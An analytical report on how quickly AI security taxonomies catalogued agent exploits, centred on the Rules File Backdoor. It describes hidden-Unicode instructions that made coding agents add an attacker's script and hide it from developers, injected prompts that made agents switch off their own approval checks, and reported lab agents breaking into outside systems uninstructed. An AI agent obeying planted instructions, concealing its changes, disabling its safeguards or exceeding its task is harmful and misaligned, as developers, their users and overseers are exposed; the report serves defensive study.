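A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software puts it back into the prompt. Without an instruction file, a developer would have to explain the project's conventions to the coding agent in every session. Karliner, of Pillar Security, describes rules files as a place for coding standards, best practices and notes on the project's architecture. Cursor usually keeps them in the .cursor/rules folder. AGENTS.md serves the same purpose for several coding agents, so a project doesn't need a separate file for each.

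The agent's software adds these rules to the prompt, where they look like directions from the people who run the project. This makes rules files harder to defend than email. A copilot never needs to obey an email, so its designers can try to make the model treat all email as information. An agent's designers can't do that with a rules file, because the file is useful only if the agent follows it.

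Developers normally store the file in the project's repository along with the code. Anyone who copies the repository or downloads the latest changes also gets the rules, and an agent that supports that type of file will read them. The attacker only has to get the text accepted once. Karliner lists several ways to do this:

- sharing a "helpful" rules file on a forum or in an online directory of rules
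- proposing a change to a popular open-source project
- putting the file in a starter template for new projects

Poisoned rules often survive when someone forks a project (copies it to develop separately), so cleaning up the original repository wouldn't clean up the forks. Karliner gives no count of poisoned files in real projects, so this describes how the attack could spread but isn't evidence that it has.

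### The Rules File Backdoor

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that appeared to contain only harmless advice about web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent to create a simple HTML page, it added a line that loaded a script from a website the attacker controlled. Its reply to the developer didn't mention the script.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no visible shape. Some have ordinary uses, such as joining parts of an emoji or marking the direction of Arabic text. One block, called Tags, contains an invisible counterpart of each English letter, numbered 917,504 higher. An attacker can use these to write a sentence that is invisible on screen. A model can still process it, because software passes on the characters' numbers whether or not they have a shape. Karliner mentions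 zero-width joiners and text-direction markers, and lists the Tags block among his references.

According to MITRE's case study, the hidden text told the agent to decode and follow the instructions, presented the script as a company security policy, and told the agent not to mention the change. The claim about company policy was meant to overcome any reluctance to add an unknown script.

The same attack worked on GitHub Copilot. SC Media reports that both assistants added the script when asked for a page and neither mentioned it in its reply. Karliner demonstrates the attack once on each product and gives no success rate, so the evidence is similar to that for tool poisoning.

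An obvious script is also relatively easy to catch. Karliner suggests that a malicious rule could make an agent prefer weak encryption, write login checks that someone can bypass, or add "debugging" code that leaks passwords. A reviewer might well miss those changes in a large project.

The invisible characters hide the malicious instructions, but the attack can work without them. A malicious sentence in plain English could do the same damage in the middle of a long file that nobody read. The exploit class here therefore includes all poisoned instruction files, with or without hidden text.

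In February 2023, 754 days before Pillar disclosed the Rules File Backdoor, Greshake and colleagues described planting instructions in public code. A coding assistant might read such text while looking at nearby code, but it wouldn't normally treat it as instructions for the whole project. This is a close precedent, but the lag here starts with Pillar's disclosure because the Rules File Backdoor relies on the authority an assistant gives to its instruction file.

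### Who was responsible?

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration the next day, and Cursor repeated its position on 8 March. Pillar reported the attack to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

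The vendors had a reasonable argument, because the developer chose to use the file and the malicious line was visible in the finished page. Someone who read all the generated code could have spotted it, even though the instruction behind it was hidden. But people use coding agents largely to avoid writing and checking every line, and the agent didn't mention the script, which made a careful check less likely. The rules file also looked clean in GitHub's review screen, so maintainers could have read it carefully and still approved it.

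On 1 May 2025, 44 days after the disclosure, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). GitHub advises people to open such a file in an editor that displays the hidden characters and check whether they are needed. The announcement refers to Pillar's research.

The warning should help with this version of the attack, but it won't appear for malicious rules written in visible text. Because the warning appears on github.com, someone who downloads a repository without viewing the file there won't see it. MITRE's case study lists the warning as GitHub Copilot's response but omits GitHub's earlier reply about user responsibility, which makes the company look more receptive than it was at first.

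Neither Karliner nor the case study gives a CVE number for the attack, which is unsurprising because both vendors had declined to treat it as a flaw in their products. Their refusal also makes a taxonomy entry more useful, because developers can't learn about the attack from patch notes if there is no patch.

### Agents that rewrote their own settings

In August 2025, researchers published two related flaws that did receive CVE numbers. In both, injected text led a coding agent to change its own settings.

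GitHub Copilot's agent could edit a project's settings file without asking the developer (CVE-2025-53773). The security blog Embrace the Red showed that an injected prompt could make the agent turn on automatic approval for its tools. The agent could then run commands on the developer's computer without asking.

Cursor's agent needed permission to edit an existing MCP settings file, but not to create one (CVE-2025-54135). If a project had no such file, an injected prompt could make the agent create it and list a command there as a new tool server. Cursor would then run the command. Aim Labs, the team that found EchoLeak, reported the flaw.

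The vendors fixed both problems, unlike the Rules File Backdoor, probably because these agents had bypassed a safeguard their makers had promised. In the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor and Copilot were following a rules file as they were supposed to, however bad the rules were.

A poisoned rules file is malicious before the agent reads it, whereas in attacks that exploit the settings flaws, the agent reads malicious text from somewhere else and then changes the settings file. An attacker could combine the two by using prompt injection to make an agent add malicious rules to a shared repository, which would then affect other people's agents.

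### Attacks on Amazon Q and OpenClaw

An attacker tried something similar on a real product within four months of Pillar's disclosure. On 13 July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent with every confirmation turned off and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension on 17 July and replaced it by 25 July. Amazon said no customers were harmed because a syntax error had stopped the code from working.

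This attack (CVE-2025-8217) used a repository to deliver instructions to a coding agent, but the instructions were in the extension's code, not in an instruction file. It is evidence that criminals were interested in the method, but it isn't a real-world case of a poisoned rules file.

The closest cases from 2026 in ATLAS involve OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In February, the security company HiddenLayer put a prompt injection on a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a script that added malicious instructions to the agent's future system prompts. Because the agent kept loading those instructions, the attacker could keep sending it new commands without using the web page again.

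Another OpenClaw flaw from the same month, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker change the agent's settings without manipulating the model. If the user clicked a malicious link, the attacker got the token that controlled the agent. The attacker could then use the token to turn off confirmations and run the agent's commands directly on the user's computer instead of in an isolated container.

MITRE's accounts of these attacks don't include success rates. The closest figure is for a poisoned OpenClaw skill, which 16 people downloaded and ran in its first eight hours in a public registry. That figure measures how quickly people installed a malicious add-on, so it doesn't show how often an agent obeys a malicious instruction file.

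### Does AML.T0081 match the attack?

MITRE created Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) on 30 September 2025. MITRE's release notes list it in the September update, so it must have become public on or very close to that date. The creation date was 196 days after Pillar's disclosure and 216 days after the private report to Cursor.

The technique covers attackers who modify an agent's configuration files "on a system". The change outlasts a single session and affects every agent that shares the configuration. MITRE's examples include altering the system prompt, embedding hidden instructions to steal data, replacing the agent's knowledge sources, and turning off a requirement for human approval.

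Much of this fits a poisoned rules file, which persists, can affect many agents and may contain hidden instructions. But the wording suggests an attacker who can already change files on the victim's computer. In the Rules File Backdoor, the attacker may never access that computer, because the developer downloads the file voluntarily. If the developer is copying the project for the first time, there is no older configuration to modify.

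This difference affects what a defender would do. A security team that read AML.T0081 literally might set up an alert for unexpected changes to configuration files on developers' machines. But poisoned rules that arrived in a routine update from the project's repository would look like an expected change. To catch them, the team would have to inspect rules before accepting them into the repository, which is much closer to reviewing code.

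MITRE reads the technique more broadly. In its case study, MITRE applies AML.T0081 to the moment when users download the latest rules file and replace their existing configuration. This is good evidence that MITRE considers the attack covered, but the case study came 38 days after the technique, so readers in October 2025 couldn't have used it as a guide.

AML.T0081 matches the settings flaws of August 2025 much better. Copilot and Cursor changed configuration files on the victim's system, and the Copilot attack turned off human approval, which is one of the technique's examples. MITRE added the technique within about two months of those disclosures. It may not have been responding to them, because the technique was part of the batch it adapted from Zenity's catalogue.

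On balance, AML.T0081 counts as broad coverage of poisoned instruction files rather than a dedicated entry, because it also includes changes to tool settings and knowledge sources that have nothing to do with instructions.

### The ATLAS case study

MITRE's case study on the Rules File Backdoor, AML.CS0041, has a creation date of 7 November 2025. It describes the attack by name and correctly dates it to 18 March, so it counts as a named mention after 234 days. Its modification date is the same as its creation date, which suggests the text hasn't changed since.

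The case study divides the attack into nine steps, each with a different technique:

| Step | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Put a malicious script on a public website | AML.T0079 |
| Write the prompt for the coding agent | AML.T0065 |
| Hide the prompt with invisible characters | AML.T0068 |
| Share the rules file where developers will find it | AML.T0010.001 |
| Wait for users to download it and replace their configuration | AML.T0081 |
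| Have the agent read the file and follow the prompt | AML.T0051.000 |
| Present the script as company policy to get past the agent's safeguards | AML.T0054 |
| Keep the change out of the agent's replies | AML.T0067 |
| Harm people through the finished software | AML.T0048.003 |

MITRE classifies the prompt injection step as direct (AML.T0051.000), although a stranger's text reaches the model in a file. MITRE may have reasoned that the agent treats its rules like instructions from the user. An analyst who looked only at case studies of indirect prompt injection would miss this case.

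### OWASP and NIST

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, 266 days after the disclosure. A poisoned rules file fits Agent Goal Hijack. It could also fit a supply-chain risk, because victims receive it inside something they chose to download. Either category would cover the attack only broadly. If the list also names rules files in an example, then it took the same 266 days to mention them by name, but no such example is confirmed.

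The prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2026 LLM list now includes injections that persist in an agent's memory. Instruction files also persist, but people share and review them like code, while an agent's memory usually belongs to one user. The entry therefore covers a similar attack but doesn't give poisoned instruction files their own category. The MCP Top 10 beta is less relevant because an agent can read an instruction file without using MCP.

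NIST approved the second edition of AI 100-2 two days after the disclosure and published it four days later, which left almost no time to include the attack by name. The entry on indirect prompt injection, which dates from the first edition, covers the attack broadly. It is unconfirmed whether any of NIST's other documents on agents names poisoned instruction files.

The table gives the lags from 18 March 2025.

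| Taxonomy | Entry | Date | Level of match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection | 1 August 2023 | Broad coverage | −595 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | 25 October 2023 | Broad coverage | −510 days |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | 4 January 2024 | Broad coverage | −439 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | 30 September 2025 | Broad coverage | 196 days |
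| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0041, case study on the Rules File Backdoor | 7 November 2025 | Named mention | 234 days |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | 9 December 2025 | Broad coverage | 266 days |
| MITRE ATLAS | None apparent in the July 2026 version | None | Own entry | Open; at least 500 days |
| OWASP and NIST | None confirmed | None | Own entry | Open |

The 500 days end on 31 July 2026, the date of the newest entries in that version of ATLAS. MITRE (2026) now releases ATLAS monthly, so a later version could have added an entry. The open lag does not prove that the class still had none at the end of the year.

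### One attack, several entries

ATLAS divides the attack among several techniques, so the lag depends on which one is counted. It is −510 days for prompt injection, 196 days for the configuration technique, and at least 500 days if only an entry specifically for poisoned instruction files counts. The shortest and longest lags differ by at least 1,010 days.

Averaging the lags for the separate parts of the attack gives a misleading result. Three of the relevant ATLAS entries are prompt injection (−510 days), staging a malicious file on a website (29 days) and modifying an agent's configuration (196 days). Their average is −95 days, which would suggest that ATLAS covered the attack three months before Pillar disclosed it, but ATLAS didn't add the configuration entry until more than six months after the disclosure.

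A better rule is to wait for the last necessary part. If the attack became public on date D, and the entries for its necessary steps are dated E₁, E₂ and so on, then:

lag to complete coverage = latest of (E₁, E₂, …) − D

For the three entries above, the result is 196 days. This rule fits how people use ATLAS, since an analyst can't describe the whole attack until every necessary step has an entry.

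The lag still depends on which steps are necessary. A strict reader could reject AML.T0081 because the attacker never modifies anything on the victim's system. If the general supply-chain entry is enough to cover the file's arrival, the configuration step then drops out of the calculation and the lag falls to 29 days. If the attack needs an entry for malicious instructions in a shared file, that entry is still missing and the lag has not ended. A stricter reading can therefore make MITRE look much faster or much slower, so anyone quoting a figure for a divided attack should name the entry it counts to.

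Even with every part covered, a reader needs the case study to see how the parts fit together, so its 234 days are probably the most useful single figure for someone who wanted to find this attack in ATLAS. The case study is still a little awkward to find, because the matrix shows techniques first and a reader has to open the right one to reach it.

The maturity labels also become harder to interpret. MITRE rates AML.T0081 as Demonstrated but the supply-chain technique in the same case study as Realized. The Realized rating may be based on other attacks, such as the one on Amazon Q, which MITRE also maps to the supply-chain technique.

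Dividing the attack still makes sense. Each ATLAS technique describes one method, and several of the methods in this attack are useful in others. A single entry for the whole attack would repeat much of what ATLAS already contains. The parts also need different defences. A scanner can find invisible characters, maintainers can review changes to the rules, and developers can check the generated code for unfamiliar scripts.

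But an entry could cover the central mechanism without describing all nine steps. ATLAS already has the technique AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which covers lasting changes to what an agent reads. It has sub-techniques for the agent's memory and for a conversation thread, and instruction files would fit as a third. In July 2026, MITRE also added "skill instruction files" to its sub-technique for poisoned tool definitions, so it evidently considers malicious standing instructions worth naming when they come with a tool. That addition doesn't cover a rules file in an ordinary repository, because the file isn't a tool.

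## Have the taxonomies become faster?

MITRE now updates ATLAS about once a month, compared with three or four times a year until 2024. OWASP and NIST have not sped up updates to their main AI taxonomies in the same way. There is little evidence that editors at any of the three decide sooner that an attack is new. The time taken to make that decision accounts for most of the lag in ATLAS.

### The three exploit classes compared

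The table gives each lag in days. Zero-click theft has two columns because its lag depends heavily on whether the count starts with EchoLeak or the ChatGPT demonstration of May 2023. "Open" means a matching entry is missing or unconfirmed.

| Taxonomy and level of match | Poisoned tool descriptions | Zero-click theft, from EchoLeak | Zero-click theft, from May 2023 | Poisoned instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
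| OWASP, broad coverage | −609 | −680 | 62 to 92 | −595 |
| OWASP, named mention | Open | 181 | 579 at most | Open |
| OWASP, own entry | Open (beta only) | Open | Open | Open |
| MITRE ATLAS, broad coverage | −524 | −595 | 147 to 177 | −510 |
| MITRE ATLAS, named mention | 304 | 384 | 152 to 182 | 234 |
| MITRE ATLAS, own entry | 486 | −57 | 685 to 715 | Open; at least 500 |
| NIST, broad coverage | −453 | −79 | 663 to 693 | −439 |
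| NIST, named mention | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| NIST, own entry | Open | Open | Open | Open |

For named mentions, the EchoLeak column shows the days until the first mention of EchoLeak itself, and the May 2023 column shows the days until the first description of the image trick. The 486-day figure is for poisoned descriptions specifically. ATLAS added an entry for tool poisoning in general after 363 days.

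The broad-coverage figures can't show whether the taxonomies have become faster. If the same old entry covers two attacks disclosed a year apart, the later attack's lag is 365 days lower. A chart of these figures would therefore show steady improvement even if nobody had edited the taxonomies since 2023.

Dedicated entries would be a better test, but ATLAS is the only finished document that has any for these three classes. The 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list comes close to having one for tool descriptions. SC Media reports that the list's entry on hidden context exposure covers tool schemas, the structured definitions of an agent's tools. But that entry is about attackers reading the schemas, so a developer who followed it would keep passwords out of them and might never check them for malicious instructions.

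### Memory poisoning

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later conversations. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document. If the assistant saves the attacker's text as a note, it will add that text to later conversations until the user finds and deletes the note.

Researchers showed this attack in 2024, and MITRE created a sub-technique for it, AML.T0080.000, on 30 September 2025. The lag is between 273 and 638 days, depending on which day in 2024 the count starts. MITRE released the sub-technique the same month, so publication added almost nothing to the delay.

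OWASP gave memory poisoning a category 70 days after MITRE did. Its agentic list of 9 December 2025 includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), a lag of 343 to 708 days. The category also covers other stored material that an agent reads, but the attack appears in its title. None of the three main classes appears in a category title in OWASP's finished lists. NIST's AI 100-2 covers memory poisoning only broadly, in its entry on indirect prompt injection.

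### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that people run on their own computers, shows how quickly MITRE can respond to a series of incidents, although it is a product and not an exploit class.

Some owners had left the OpenClaw agent's control panel exposed to outsiders. Researchers also distributed a malicious skill through the public registry, and others took control of the agent through a malicious link or a prompt injection on a web page. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that MITRE mapped these incidents to ATLAS and drew the flow of the attacks. MITRE then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one should do more good than blocking a step attackers can easily replace.

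| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Researchers show how to distribute a poisoned skill through OpenClaw's registry |
| 30 January | Created-date of two ATLAS entries, Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host |
| 3 February | Last incident covered by MITRE's report |
| 9 February | MITRE clears and announces the report |
| February | ATLAS 5.4.0 adds Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host |
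| 30 March | Created-date of AI Agent Tool Poisoning and the rug pull technique |

MITRE finished the report within six days of the last incident. Two of the relevant techniques have creation dates ten days before the report, so MITRE was probably drafting entries while the incidents were still happening. It may also have started on them for other reasons, since neither technique is specific to OpenClaw.

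The exact number of techniques that came from this work is unclear. *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party summary, reports that the investigation identified seven new techniques, but lists only two additions for the February release. It also states that its technique counts come mainly from Vectra AI, not from MITRE's own changelog.

MITRE published the entry Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool 306 to 333 days after Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning. A malicious skill is a poisoned tool, so under the rule that a second product doesn't restart the clock, this is the lag for the class. The entry came out 1 to 58 days after researchers demonstrated the malicious OpenClaw skill. That lag is short compared with the others, but it measures how fast MITRE responded to an attack on a popular new product when the class was already public.

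The exposed control panels don't give a clear measure of the lag either, because people were leaving administration pages open to the internet long before AI agents existed. An exposed panel may be more dangerous when it controls an agent with access to someone's files and passwords.

### MITRE's monthly releases

In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases to deliver updates faster. They attributed the change to Secure AI, the project that MITRE runs with its member companies.

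Releases had already become more frequent by then. MITRE lists three updates in 2021 (starting in June), three in 2022, four in 2023, three in 2024 and five between March and October 2025. Vectra AI lists another in November 2025.

The formula for irregular releases gives a rough estimate of how much time a monthly schedule saves. From June 2021 to October 2025 there were 17 gaps between updates, ranging from one month to seven. The gaps add up to 52 months and their squares to 216, so the average wait for the next update was:

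216 ÷ (2 × 52) = 2.1 months, or about 63 days

If updates come out exactly monthly, an entry waits half a month on average, or about 15 days. The change therefore shortens the average wait by about 48 days. The true reduction may be larger, because some of the older updates may have contained no new attacks.

MITRE seems to have kept to a monthly schedule until July. Between 30 March and 31 July 2026, it added a new group of entries or, in May, made a bulk edit every 23 to 35 days, with an average gap of 31 days. The version labels also fit a monthly schedule. A third-party page, *mitre atlas*, reproduces details of a version 2026.05, and MITRE labels a later one 2026.07. Both versions have the same modified date in their headers, probably because MITRE didn't update it for July.

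No release after 2026.07 has been confirmed, so it is unclear whether MITRE kept to the schedule through the autumn. Version 2026.07 contains entries dated 31 July, so the next one would have been due around the end of August.

ATLAS has also grown quickly. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, not counting sub-techniques. Vectra AI gives 84 for November, and the May 2026 version had 101. MITRE is adding a lot of material, but this growth doesn't show that the lag is getting shorter, because many of the additions could be old attacks.

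Cunningham and Dotter also announced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, part of a new process for analysing major AI incidents and giving defenders guidance sooner. They don't name the incident, but OpenClaw is the most likely candidate. MITRE published its OpenClaw report during the same phase of work, and Sundar thanks the Secure AI project lead for contributing to it.

A rapid report can come out in days partly because existing ATLAS techniques can describe most of an incident. It helps defenders while the incident is in the news, but someone who consults the matrix a year later will find any new methods there only if MITRE has added them. One rapid report also isn't enough to show that the next will be as quick.

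### OWASP, NIST and ATT&CK in 2026

The gap between editions of OWASP's LLM list has grown from about 15 months between the first and second to about 21 months between the second and third, which came out in August 2026.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that OWASP leaves agent attacks to its agentic list, so a new edition of the LLM list may not add categories for them. A second edition of the agentic list is unconfirmed, so there may have been no new edition for agent exploits to enter since December 2025.

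OWASP has published other material on agents more often. By June 2026 it had published a new version of its report on the state of agentic AI security. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 report catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 report ties nearly every category of agentic risk to CVE records, vendor advisories or breach reports. In the new report, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list. Almost any attack based on prompt injection therefore fits easily into an existing category, which reduces the pressure to create a new one.

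OWASP (2026) introduced an Agent Control Standard in September, when it announced the LLM list. Its guide for builders and defenders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), followed in the autumn and includes advice on supply-chain security and runtime protection. Neither is a new edition of a Top 10, so they don't shorten any lag in the table.

NIST can also publish quickly outside its taxonomy. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. On 16 October, 155 days later, it published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The first two editions of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, were 445 days apart, and if the 2025 edition is still the latest, it was 571 days old when the practices came out.

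MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants in the May workshop also discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Shared terms could make it easier to compare incidents across organisations. These plans don't include a new edition of AI 100-2.

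MITRE's ATT&CK, the older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary networks, is a useful comparison because it accepts only techniques that real adversaries have used. In June 2026, IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* reported that Anthropic had analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and mapped the attackers' methods to ATT&CK. Anthropic concluded that the framework didn't fully capture what made AI-enabled attackers dangerous.

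MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026, adding techniques for attacks that use or target AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report, lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among them. ATT&CK therefore added prompt injection 1,492 days after Willison named it. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue took 408 days, almost three years less. ATT&CK kept to its twice-yearly schedule throughout, so its stricter rule on evidence seems a much more likely reason for the difference than its release dates.

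### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, it emerged that AI laboratories' own agents had entered the systems of outside organisations during tests. These incidents are hard to place in a taxonomy of attacks because nobody had told the agents to break in.

MITRE defines most ATLAS tactics by what "the adversary is trying to" do, such as stealing data or avoiding detection. Under lateral movement (moving from one compromised system to another), it describes AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. An analyst could use ATLAS to label many of the steps in an incident like July's, but would have to treat the laboratory's own agent as the adversary. It is unconfirmed whether ATLAS has a dedicated entry for such incidents.

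OWASP's lists fit better because they describe risks, which don't always need an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine describes excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions after "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" model outputs, and the first two kinds don't require an attacker. OWASP has listed excessive agency since August 2023, nearly three years before the incidents. Its agentic list also has Rogue Agents (ASI10), a category for agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. If that counts as the incidents' own entry, the lag is between −204 and −234 days.

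The closest official treatment is in the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They write "SI control incident", which a reader searching for "AI incident" could easily miss.

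An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system of any kind or its information. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen.

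"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent sends out a private key because it followed instructions in a poisoned tool description, the agencies would treat that action as instructed, so it would not itself be a control incident. If the agent breaks into an outside server because that seems a good way to finish its test, the break-in probably would be a control incident. The definition therefore excludes all three main exploit classes, which depend on an attacker's instructions.

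This distinction seems sensible, since a filter for malicious text wouldn't stop an agent that exceeds its task when no such text is present. But it may be difficult to apply soon after an incident, because investigators would first have to rule out an injected prompt, which could be anywhere in the material the agent had read.

The document came out 77 to 107 days after the incidents, depending on which day in July the count starts from. It isn't clear that the incidents prompted it, because the May workshop came before them. It also doesn't count as inclusion in AI 100-2, because it sets out practices and defines a type of incident but doesn't classify attacks. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask organisations to share details of control incidents and near-misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate.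 Those details could later provide material for taxonomies.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest, but a company does need different advice when an outside agent has entered its systems than the laboratory running that agent needs.

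### Faster publication and faster recognition

Before an attack gets its own entry in ATLAS, MITRE has to decide that it differs enough from the existing entries and then publish the new one. Monthly releases speed up publication, but most of the delay came before that step.

Most of the ATLAS lags are measured to the date an entry was created. The 363 days for tool poisoning therefore exclude the wait for a release, which was probably no more than a month. Monthly releases could shorten the time before an entry is created if editors draft entries to meet each deadline, but nothing so far shows that they have.

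Deciding whether an attack is new also involves some judgement. Zenity calls AI agent clickbait a new class of attack that traditional security models lack. One of its examples, a web page with instructions hidden in its code, is very close to what Greshake and colleagues did to Bing in 2023. Other examples, such as a malicious link presented as a required next step, are more distinctive. If the whole class counts as new, the delay is measured from a much later date than if it counts as a variation on indirect prompt injection.

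The next table puts the five cases in order of first disclosure, using only ATLAS because it has the most complete dates.

| Case | First shown | Named mention | Own entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click theft (image trick) | May 2023 | 152 to 182 days | 685 to 715 days |
| Memory poisoning | 2024 | No earlier mention confirmed | 273 to 638 days |
| Poisoned instruction files | 18 March 2025 | 234 days | Open; at least 500 days |
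| Tool poisoning | 1 April 2025 | 304 days | 363 days |
| OpenClaw's malicious skills | January 2026 | 1 to 58 days | None separate from tool poisoning |

Excluding OpenClaw, later exploits took longer to be mentioned by name. The time exploits took to get their own entries shows no clear trend, especially since one case is still open. Any impression that MITRE has become faster therefore depends on OpenClaw, the case that is least clearly a new class. Even if the disclosure date had no effect on speed, the most recent of five cases would be the fastest one time in five.

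Counting only completed cases also makes recent lags look shorter, because recent attacks that take longer to enter a taxonomy are not counted yet. The newest entries in the July version of ATLAS date from 31 July 2026, so an attack first shown in January 2026 can have a completed lag of at most 211 days in that version. Every completed own-entry lag in the table is longer than that. Another new class of attack that appeared in January would still be missing from ATLAS, and from any list of completed cases, if MITRE handled it at its earlier speed.

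A fair test would start with attacks first disclosed after May 2026, when MITRE announced the monthly schedule, and follow all of them for at least two years. That would leave enough time for an entry to appear even if it took as long as the one for the image trick.

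## What makes an update fast or slow?

Infrequent releases explain much of the delay at NIST but little of it in ATLAS, where MITRE had several chances to add tool poisoning before it did. All three taxonomies seem to add an exploit more slowly when a broader entry already covers it, and outsiders can probably speed up additions to ATLAS by submitting drafted entries. OWASP and MITRE document some of these causes themselves, but the rest are inferred from a handful of cases, which usually had several causes at once. Staff and budget cuts at NIST and MITRE are well documented, but whether they affected either taxonomy is not.

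### Waiting for a release

Part of every lag is the wait for the next release. This wait averages half the gap between releases when they are evenly spaced, and more when the gaps vary. The table compares the wait for several taxonomies, including OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, and leaves out review time and any content freeze.

| Taxonomy | Releases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, new schedule | Monthly | 15 days |
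| MITRE ATLAS, June 2021 to October 2025 | Irregular | 63 days |
| MITRE ATT&CK | April and October | 91 days |
| NIST AI 100-2, as planned | Yearly | 183 days |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Gaps of about 15 and 21 months | About 280 days |
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | Every three or four years | About 550 to 730 days |

NIST announced a plan to update AI 100-2 yearly when it released the 2025 edition. The last row is based on CPO Magazine's account of how often OWASP has revised the web list since 2003.

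In ATLAS, these waits are much too short to explain the lags. Tool poisoning took 363 days to get an entry, and subtracting the full 63-day wait of the older schedule still leaves 300. The image trick behind EchoLeak took 685 to 715 days from its first demonstration, which leaves more than 600 after the same subtraction. The remaining time includes the review, any period when nobody at MITRE was working on the attack, and any delay from a decision to leave it out of an update. MITRE doesn't publish enough detail to separate them.

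The gap is even wider in ATT&CK. The average wait for its next scheduled release is 91 days, but prompt injection took 1,492 days to be added and was left out of eight scheduled releases. MITRE can also publish outside its April and October schedule, as it did with a smaller release in August 2026.

A release also takes work unrelated to new attacks. The biggest changes to ATT&CK in October 2025 were to how it describes detection, according to MITRE's release notes. The biggest changes in April 2026 included splitting one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two. This work presumably leaves the editors less time for new techniques, though MITRE doesn't say so.

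Release dates matter much more at NIST. Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning eight days after the 2025 edition came out, so even an on-time yearly update would not have included it for another 357 days. If NIST has not issued a newer edition, the update was 206 days overdue by 16 October 2026.

NIST can replace the report by Vassilev and colleagues quickly when it wants to. Its notes on the report record a corrected PDF on 1 April 2025, the day of the tool poisoning disclosure. That version updated the authors' affiliations and improved the figure descriptions for people using screen readers. When NIST found another error in June, it left the correction for a future update or revision.

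A new edition wouldn't necessarily have ended the lag. The image trick was 22 months old when NIST published the 2025 edition, and NIST still covered it only broadly. OWASP's agentic list also had no separate categories for EchoLeak, tool poisoning or the Rules File Backdoor, though it came out within nine months of their disclosures.

### An older entry that already fits

Editors have less reason to write a new entry when an old one covers the attack. OWASP left a threat out of its 2025 guide to agents because its LLM list already covered it, and MITRE asks ATT&CK contributors to search the existing techniques before proposing a new one. MITRE also reused an ATLAS entry in September 2025 by renaming the plugin technique to suit agent tools.

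The measured intervals mostly fit this pattern. All three taxonomies had an entry for indirect prompt injection before anyone disclosed EchoLeak, tool poisoning or the Rules File Backdoor. OWASP and NIST have no confirmed final entry dedicated to any of these attacks.

A limit of ten categories also makes new entries harder to add. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) says that some overlap among ten categories is almost unavoidable. It sorts 248 types of weakness into those categories, with at most 40 in each, so a newly described weakness is far more likely to be added to an existing category than to get its own. ATLAS has no fixed number of techniques, which may be why it is the only one of the three taxonomies with finished entries that closely match these attacks.

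MITRE still reuses ATLAS entries where it can. ATLAS already listed the techniques MITRE found most often in its OpenClaw investigation: direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration.

But an older entry doesn't always prevent a new one. MITRE and OWASP both gave memory poisoning its own entry in 2025, even though prompt injection arguably covered it already. MITRE did the same for tool poisoning in 2026.

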